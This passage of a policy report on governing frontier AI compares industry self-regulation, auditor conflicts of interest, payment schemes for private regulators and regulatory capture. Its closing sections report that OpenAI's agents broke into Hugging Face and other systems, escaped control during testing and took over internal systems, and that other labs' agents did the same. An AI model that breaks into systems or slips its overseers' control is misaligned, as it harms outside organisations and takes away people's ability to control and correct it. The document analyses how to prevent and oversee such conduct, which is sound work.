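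A binding version would have to come from Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk frameworks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors were still rewriting it in late November. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version would let stricter state laws survive. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, because Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House.

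### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried self-regulation with and without sanctions. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Members reported their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

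Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's register of toxic releases to follow chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. Members polluted more than comparable non-members, and after the programme began they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use membership as cover, since nothing happened to those that ignored the codes.

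Companies that join such a programme may differ from those that stay out, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in 2013, using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent. But in a companion study they found that members had far fewer accidents, possibly because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while emissions harm its neighbours. If so, a pledge without sanctions works best for risks that a company already has reason to avoid.

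American nuclear operators built a stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of engineers into each plant every year or two and grades it from 1 to 5. The public does not see the grades, but the companies' chief executives hear them at a closed annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

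Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) through interviews and documents for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Rees had no comparison group, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened supervision in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to INPO.

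Peer pressure alone had little effect at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO criticised for years. In March 1987, the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a damning assessment, and the company's president and chairman both left in 1988. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it.

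INPO had inspectors, while Responsible Care relied on self-reports, and an insurer and a regulator could make a bad INPO grade expensive. Nuclear operators also had less reason to fight each other, because most sold electricity in their own territories and helping a neighbour run its reactor safely did not lose them customers. AI developers share a common fate to some extent, as nuclear operators did, since the FTC opened its investigation into several companies after a run of break-ins by AI systems. But they compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety lesson with a rival may help the rival win them.

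### The limits set by competition law

A single developer can usually refuse to work with a careless one. If several agree to do so, they risk an antitrust case, because an agreement among competitors to shut out another company is a classic restraint of trade. Arguing that the agreement serves a good cause is a weak defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had argued that competition was dangerous because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court did not accept this argument.

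Four paying subscribers made a similar argument on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, over an alleged agreement to slow down AI development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that most of the alleged coordination happened on one day, when rival leaders publicly endorsed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to an agreement to do so because subscribers would get less for their money.

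Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government in his essay for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Accord's regular meetings on standards may also raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

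A waiver that covers conversations might not cover punishment. Nvidia, for example, could badly hurt a careless developer by refusing to sell it chips, but it would lose the sale, and making that decision jointly with the developer's rivals would risk another lawsuit. Under an arrangement like INPO's, the rivals would only inspect and report, and an insurer or public agency would separately decide the penalty for a bad report.

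## Auditors paid by the companies they check

INPO's inspectors work for the whole nuclear industry, so no single plant can fire them. An AI company usually chooses its own auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Several researchers have looked for ways to pay auditors so that they don't lose money by being strict, and one team tested one on several hundred factories in India.

### Licensed private regulators

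Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, want private organisations to do more than audit. They would take over most of a regulator's work, in five steps:

1. A government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators whose methods can achieve that result.
3. Each developer must sign a contract with one of them and pay for its services, but it may choose which one and may switch later.
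4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the developer and can fine it.
5. The government measures the results and can suspend or withdraw a private regulator's licence.

Private regulators should compete only on price and efficiency because they all have to achieve the same result, so in theory a developer gains nothing by looking for a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield want to involve private firms mainly because governments can't match the industry's money and talent. In 2017, Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Clark worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote the proposal and later co-founded Anthropic, and the proposal would cover both companies.

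*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) applies the idea to red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. A group of experts would license firms whose tests justify high confidence that a model can't help terrorists make biological weapons. At first the experts would have to judge for themselves what counts as high confidence, then develop more precise criteria with experience.

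Success at preventing AI catastrophes is much harder to measure than success at preventing car accidents. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year under a strict regulator and a 2 percent chance under a lax one. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one 90 percent. A government that waits for results can hardly tell which regulator is strict, so it has to test the models or repeat some of the audits itself. Precise targets work better for common failures. *Regulatory Markets* cites a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and at most 5 percent of those it should answer.

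Clark and Hadfield accept that a private regulator might help its clients cheat. They reply that a government would have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies, and that regulators would have a reason to expose competitors who cheat. They also warn that competition among regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Frontier AI is close to that. A private regulator with three equally large clients loses a third of its income when one leaves.

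### Bounties and vigilant incentives

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, added private regulators to the race model. The regulator first chooses between costly and cheap detection. In the main example, costly detection catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, and cheap detection never does. Two competing companies see this choice and then decide whether to work safely. The regulator slows any company it catches to half the speed of a safe one.

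A company can always work safely, always work unsafely, or work safely only when the regulator has chosen costly detection. In the dilemma zone, companies tend to do the last of these, because a 60 percent chance of losing so much speed makes shortcuts unprofitable, while shortcuts that nobody can detect remain profitable.

Without government money, a regulator with cheap detection breaks even, and one with costly detection loses 1. The government can't directly see which kind of detection a regulator uses, so a flat payment to all of them would change nothing. Bova and colleagues compare two other ways to pay. Under a bounty incentive, the government pays a regulator only when the regulator catches an unsafe company. Under a vigilant incentive, the government always pays, but takes the money back if the regulator misses a violation. The table shows what a regulator earns if the payment is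 1.2.

| What the companies do | Bounty, costly detection | Bounty, cheap detection | Vigilant, costly detection | Vigilant, cheap detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always work unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Work safely only under costly detection | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows companies that adapt to the regulator. Under the bounty, a regulator that invests in costly detection deters every violation, so it catches nobody and loses 1. It does better with cheap detection, but the companies then take shortcuts.

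A bigger bounty doesn't help, and it can make matters worse if cheap detection sometimes works. If cheap detection catches one violation in five and the bounty is 10, a regulator using it earns 2 on average from adapting companies, while one using costly detection still loses 1. In the regulation game by Alalawi and colleagues, rewards for catching violators at least produced periods of enforcement. Here, developers can see how much the regulator has invested before they take any risk, so the regulator may never earn a bounty.

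Bova and colleagues add that regulators paid for each violation they find, like enforcers funded by fines, may accuse careful companies. A reputation system can also act as a hidden bounty if auditors who report more violations win more future work.

The vigilant incentive reverses the result in the bottom row. A regulator with costly detection deters the companies, misses nothing and keeps its 1.2, which leaves 0.2 after its costs. A regulator with cheap detection has to return the money. In general, write *g* for the payment, *r*ₕ and *r*ₗ for the regulator's own profit with costly and cheap detection, and *p*ₗ for the chance that cheap detection catches an unsafe company. With adapting companies, costly detection earns *r*ₕ + *g*. Cheap detection earns *r*ₗ + *gp*ₗ², where the square appears because two companies are racing and the regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both. Costly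 detection is therefore better if

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ)/(1 − *p*ₗ²).

With *r*ₗ = 0, *r*ₕ = −1 and *p*ₗ = 0, the payment has to exceed 1. If cheap detection caught half of all violators, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, because a careless regulator would sometimes keep it by luck.

The incentive works only partly in the simulations. If companies have got used to working safely whatever the regulator does, a regulator can switch to cheap detection and earn 1.2 instead of 0.2. Companies eventually notice and start taking shortcuts again. Regulators also stop investing in costly detection if companies always work unsafely, because they would catch both companies only 36 percent of the time and lose 0.57 on average. A payment above about 2.8 would make the investment worthwhile even then, but it would also cause over-regulation when risk is low. The modellers consider this less of a concern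 when AI can do a lot of harm to outsiders.

Bova and colleagues also simulated a government that inspects companies directly and always uses costly detection. It removed all shortcuts from the dilemma zone but caused much more over-regulation than the private regulators did. The modellers prefer private regulators partly because they give up when they can't deter companies. However, the simulated government never saves money on inspections and has no stake in the companies, so we can't infer from the simulation how a government with a conflict of interest would compare.

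### When a strict auditor loses clients

In the model, a regulator's choice of detection does not affect how many clients it has. Bova and colleagues expect that real companies would pay more to regulators who judge them favourably, and warn that such rewards could outweigh anything a government offers. They do not include these rewards in their calculations.

The following extension, an illustration and not a published result, adds one number, *m*, for the future business that a strict auditor loses. The condition becomes

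*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ + *m*)/(1 − *p*ₗ²).

With *m* = 2 and the other values as before, the payment has to exceed 3 instead of 1. At the payment of 1.2 used in the simulations, a strict auditor would lose 1.8, while a careless one would break even. A lucrative client can therefore make an incentive too small, even if it looked sufficient when the government designed it.

The government must also discover what the auditor missed before it can take any money back, and the model assumes that it always does. If it instead discovers only a share *q* of missed violations, the payment must exceed (1 + *m*)/*q* when cheap detection catches nothing.

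| Future business lost by a strict auditor | Government finds every missed violation | Finds half | Finds one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 |

Suppose the auditor stands to lose future business worth twice the extra cost of proper detection, and the government finds one missed violation in five. The auditor's payment for a missed violation then has to be fifteen times that extra cost. Combining a smaller payment with the threat of withdrawing the auditor's licence would be cheaper. If the payment is 1.2 times the extra cost, the threat works when the licence is worth more than 13.8 times the extra cost to the auditor.

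Both penalties depend on an honest party who looks for missed violations and reports them. That party needs access to the developer's systems and enough skill to find what a professional auditor overlooked. If the developer also pays or influences this second checker, the checker has the same conflict of interest as the auditor. A government with few experts can still check auditors by repeating a random sample of their audits, as long as they can't predict which ones.

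A case from American auditing shows why inspection plans need to stay secret. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. KPMG, one of the largest of these firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and reworked some of its files in advance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $50 million in 2019.

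### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

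They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers made three changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid all auditors the same fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to measure the pollution again at a random sample of plants.

In the second year, auditors in the reformed group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

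Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants emitted too much particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, but the engineers' measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut such false readings by about 80 percent.

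Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported much more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement can't have come only from selecting better auditors. Plants in the reformed group responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which is small compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

In the illustration above, random assignment reduces *m* to zero, because a plant can no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. The repeat measurements raise *q*. The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central pool but let companies choose their auditors might get a much smaller effect.

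AI audits would be harder to verify than Gujarat's pollution audits. An engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions again a week later, but nobody has an equally reliable way to judge whether a developer isolated its test systems well enough. A truthful AI audit may also change little if nobody acts on it, whereas Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, which made an honest report a real threat to a polluter.

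Random assignment itself would be easy to copy. It works even with three or four qualified auditors, if each can audit any developer. Developers might object to showing their secrets to a firm they didn't choose, which is a reasonable concern if that firm also works for a rival. Strict confidentiality rules would address this concern better than letting developers pick their auditor.

### Boeing and its own inspectors

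The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency for air safety, has long let manufacturers' employees carry out some of its checks. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of its own staff who certified parts of its aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing selected and paid them and managed their careers. The unit had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 40 supervised it.

This arrangement covered much of the certification of the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

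The US House transportation committee published its investigation in September 2020. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator. Boeing's analysis described the likely result of such a delay as catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

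Delegation was one of several causes. Boeing was under pressure to match a new Airbus model quickly, and it withheld information about the software from the FAA, whose managers sometimes sided with the company against their own engineers. But Boeing also paid the people who were supposed to resist the commercial pressure. Congress changed the rules in December 2020, so the FAA must now approve the employees a manufacturer selects for such work and can fine managers who interfere with them.

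Clark and Hadfield, who wrote before the committee finished, treated the crashes as a warning about shared public and private regulation. They drew another warning from credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that sold these investments chose the agencies and paid for the ratings. But rating agencies are at least separate companies with other clients, while Boeing's checkers worked only for Boeing.

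### Who hires the auditor of an AI company?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to protect auditors of AI companies from similar pressure. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and people moving between the industry and auditing would have to wait before taking the new job. The paper also calls for an urgent search for payment methods that make auditors less dependent on their clients, and for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US accounting board. That body could punish bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation.

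These rules would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. If the developer still selects the auditor, disclosure lets outsiders know about the stake, but the auditor has the same reason to be lenient. A waiting period prevents an auditor from moving straight into a job with its client, but the auditor still has a reason to please the client to keep next year's contract. Several of the 48 co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have relevant experience and could also gain from more demand for audits.

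An honest auditor may still miss a lot. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor can see and how far it must trust the company. They place today's best practice at the first level and recommend the second as the near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out major deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. In the terms of Bova and colleagues' model, even costly detection may currently have a rather low success rate.

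The first real test in the United States will be in Illinois, which will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The state's fines apply to developers, so the main risks for an auditor that overlooks a violation would be a lawsuit or damage to its reputation. California dropped its own audit requirement before passing SB 53, but two other bills there tried to regulate the auditors.

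SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would have let California's attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have received some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Developers could have chosen their certifier, but the attorney general could have withdrawn authorisation from any certifier that did its job badly. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. A state agency would have kept the reports and shared them with other authorities. A register makes it easier to discover an auditor's past failures, but under this bill developers would still have chosen and paid their auditors.

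In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators who are there every day could notice an ignored warning or a missing safeguard that someone visiting once a year would not see. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI, for example, might have known about the security alert that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

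The closest precedent is the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but they work for the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays them, decides when they leave and moves them to another site after some years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. The AI companies' pledges are voluntary, so a company can choose its evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement after an unwelcome report, unless it has signed away the right to do so.

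Evaluators who take no fee can still face this pressure. METR has said that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to study unreleased models. If one critical report could end that access, *m* is large even without a fee. A fixed-term contract that gives the evaluator the right to publish and lets only an outside body dismiss it would protect its independence more than refusing payment alone.

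Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House Accord because it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could fulfil the pledge with either a thorough examination or a favourable report from a firm that had helped to design its controls. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start work, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews.

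The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Stricter requirements for auditors would probably bring her company business and keep out some competitors. Her description of the gap is still correct, and anyone can check it against the one-page Accord. Her remedy deserves more scepticism, because accreditation can confirm that an auditor is competent while the companies it audits still choose and pay it.

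The table compares these arrangements with the Gujarat experiment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who punishes a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, reformed group | Researchers, by lottery | Central pool | Not the plant | Researchers, through lower pay in the second year; the state regulator |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody specifically; courts in a serious case |
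| SB 813, 2025 draft | Developer, from an approved list | Probably the developer | Developer, by switching | Attorney general |
| AB 1405, 2025 draft | Developer | Developer | Developer | Other authorities, using the agency's reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Company, unless it agrees otherwise | Depends on the agreement | Company, unless it agrees otherwise | Nobody specifically |
| White House Accord | Company | Company | Company | Nobody specifically |

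The drafts of SB 813 and AB 1405 would have introduced measures against bad auditors, but all of the American arrangements let the company choose its auditor. Legislators could change that without creating a new inspectorate. Illinois, for instance, could keep its yearly audit, collect the fee from the developer and draw the auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms.

### Would a public regulator do better?

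A government agency that did the audits itself would not have to please a paying client. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless prefers competing private bodies to a central public regulator. He expects an agency to defer to AI companies because the companies understand the technology better. He also worries that a single powerful agency would give lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies one place to lobby to slow down AI systems that could replace their work.

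Ball's practical arguments concern technology and money. He thinks that overseeing advanced AI will itself require AI, and governments adopt new tools slowly. Congress may also fail to fund this work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. Both parties supported the controls, but the bureau still had outdated computers and too little funding. Ball expects private bodies to raise enough money, partly from philanthropists.

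Under Ball's proposal, a public commission licenses the private bodies, and developers decide whether to join. Each body audits its developers once a year. Certified developers can't be sued for harm that users cause by misusing their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball leaves developers liable for what their own models do during internal use, so the protection would not have covered OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, which began in the company's own tests.

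Ball adds a collective punishment to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body. If a private body negligently ignores violations by one developer, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer that body certified loses its legal protection. This is a clever answer to the problem of lost business, because it gives developers a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

The threat to revoke an auditor's licence has to be credible. Suppose one body certifies four of the five leading developers and misses a serious violation at one of them. Revoking its licence would expose the other three companies to lawsuits, some of them perhaps careful, and the commission would face strong pressure to let the body off with a warning. There is a precedent in accounting. The audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over the Enron scandal, which left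 only four large firms. In 2005, prosecutors let KPMG, one of the four, pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, and many observers believed the prosecutors feared reducing the number to three.

Like Ball, Bova and colleagues suggest that a company would find it harder to collude with many private regulators than with one public agency, although they did not model this. But a developer that can choose its regulator needs only one that will go along with it. Competition among regulators makes collusion harder only if someone other than the developer assigns them or reliably catches the lenient ones.

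Ball's commission would still need experts who can recognise a negligent private body, and the same Congress that he expects to underfund an AI agency would have to pay for them. A small budget would go further because checking a sample of audits costs less than carrying out every audit. But if Congress doesn't provide even that, developers will choose and pay their private regulators, and nobody will check those regulators' work.

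## Governments that gain from the industry they police

An AI company can't replace the government of the state where it works, as it could an auditor that finds too much. But that government could still lose tax revenue, jobs and a lead over a rival country if the company suffers. California has more AI investment at risk than any other American state, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

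### Taxes, fees and shares

California taxes investment profits as ordinary income, at rates of up to 13.3 percent. When an employee of an AI company sells shares at a gain, the state can take a share of the profit, so its revenue falls when those gains shrink. This gives the state a financial interest in every AI company whose shareholders pay taxes there.

Attorney General Bonta has himself bargained to keep a company in California. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have complicated or stopped this plan, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). When Bonta let it go ahead that October, he announced that OpenAI had made safety commitments and promised to remain in California.

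Some public agencies, like auditors, are funded by fees from the firms they oversee. The US Office of Thrift Supervision drew its income from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could leave by switching to a different type of licence. Its largest bank, Washington Mutual, paid 12 to 15 percent of that income. According to a US Senate investigation published in 2011, examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the agency never forced it to improve its lending. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. The fees may not have caused the leniency, since regulators with other sources of income also misjudged mortgage lending in those years.

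A government can also own part of a company. The German state of Lower Saxony holds about 12 percent of Volkswagen's shares and a fifth of the votes. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and American researchers and regulators, including California's, exposed it in 2015. In 2018, prosecutors in Lower Saxony made Volkswagen pay 1 billion euros, which went into the state's budget. As a shareholder, the state indirectly bore about 120 million euros of that, far less than it received. A wish to protect a national carmaker is only one possible reason German authorities did not find the software before the Americans did.

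In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities, such as power plants and water utilities, under two American environmental laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them for it.

The US government has acquired a share of some AI revenue, though it does not own a frontier AI developer. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell one of its powerful AI chips to China if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The government therefore earns money from sales that its export-control officials are supposed to police.

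### Rivalry, donations and jobs

Governments also protect companies they see as national champions. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France hoped that Mistral, a Paris start-up, would compete with the American developers. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then advising Mistral and campaigning against strict rules. The final Act includes fines, so even three of the EU's largest economies did not get all they wanted.

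Companies can also influence enforcers through political donations. In *Flexing Muscle* (2005), Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied 63 privately operated nuclear power plants. They found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission monitored plants less closely if their parent companies spent more on politics, even though these plants complied less well. Gordon and Hafer argue that large donations show the agency that a company is willing to fight its decisions in Congress. This can work without the donor asking for a favour or the inspectors receiving any money.

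AI companies and their leaders now donate on a similar scale. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to the main fund supporting President Trump. Brockman later signed the White House Accord for OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation, so the industry's donations do not all support the same side. Nobody has yet tested whether donations change how officials enforce AI rules.

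An official may also hope to work for the company later. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the companies that later hired them, and to other likely employers. The extra patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. In AI, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, joined Anthropic soon after leaving in 2025. Her move is not evidence that the institute was lenient. A government that banned such moves would struggle to hire experts.

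### What companies know and governments don't

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and co-authors interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry could capture it. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer policymakers towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the funding of academic research, and nine the control of information. Seven described officials who deferred to companies because of their prestige, and seven described influence through the media.

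These numbers show what a small group of experts worried about, not how often those things happen. Three researchers could interview 17 people from the industry and get quite different answers. The study is more useful as a list of things to measure.

US federal agencies usually invite public comments before they make a rule, and companies could use these comments to flood officials with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. After removing very short comments, mass mailings and other unsuitable files, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, then sorted the sources by type.

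Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. All groups cited their own work, but a few organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone.

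The study measured only what commenters supplied, and a comment with few citations can still persuade. It cites earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, influence final rules more than others do. Public comments also never include the most valuable information about a safety shortcut. A company's test records, security alerts and internal messages stay inside the company until it volunteers them or is forced to hand them over.

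### Two supervisors for the same bank

The best test of whether local economic interests make an enforcer lenient comes from banking. Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which generally take turns examining the bank every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, uses this rotation to compare the two supervisors. Because both examine the same banks under the same rules on a fixed schedule, neither can end up with the worse banks.

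Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors also upgraded banks more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. Banks reported worse loans and lower profits under federal supervisors, probably because those supervisors made them admit to losses. In states where the two supervisors' ratings differed more, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid.

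Agarwal and co-authors attributed the gap partly to state and federal supervisors weighing local economic conditions differently, and partly to differences in staff and resources. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The patent study did find such an effect, so the importance of future jobs seems to vary between agencies.

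For AI, these results suggest that an enforcer is more lenient toward a company that matters to the economy the enforcer is responsible for. They do not show that federal enforcers are always stricter than state ones. A federal bank examiner had little reason to care about one town's economy, but the federal government cares a great deal about leading the world in AI. In the autumn of 2026, the state with the most AI investment sued a leading developer, while the president asked developers to police themselves.

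### The attack on Hugging Face and the lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as the foreseeable result of OpenAI's choices. The state alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous and deliberately removed protections from experimental versions. It allegedly tested them in a flawed environment without enough monitoring, while assuring the public that it kept strict control. The state also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of escape.

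Bonta's office also describes similar incidents that OpenAI and others have identified since then. OpenAI's agents allegedly gained access to databases of software code, public websites and foreign government databases with health information. Some allegedly took control of important systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

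The state's investigation became formal in September, and Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. According to the complaint, the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep working with the attorney general. NPR reports that Anthropic's and Meta's agents have also broken into systems, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the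 public about its own controls.

No court has ruled on any of these allegations. In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had put growth ahead of safety, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but he announced no new step in the case.

### Two old laws instead of the new one

The complaint's title page cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI broke it by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. Under this law, the state argues that the possible harm from unsafe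 testing outweighs the testing's value to society.

The nuisance claim addresses the harm to outsiders that the basic race model leaves out. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the public should not have to pay to protect itself against OpenAI's experiments. Nuisance law lets a court take those costs into account.

SB 53 may still play a part in the case. The Unfair Competition Law lets a prosecutor treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, so the state could use SB 53 to support its first claim. SB 53 punishes breaches of a developer's published safety framework. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies resembles such a breach, though an internal policy is not necessarily part of the framework.

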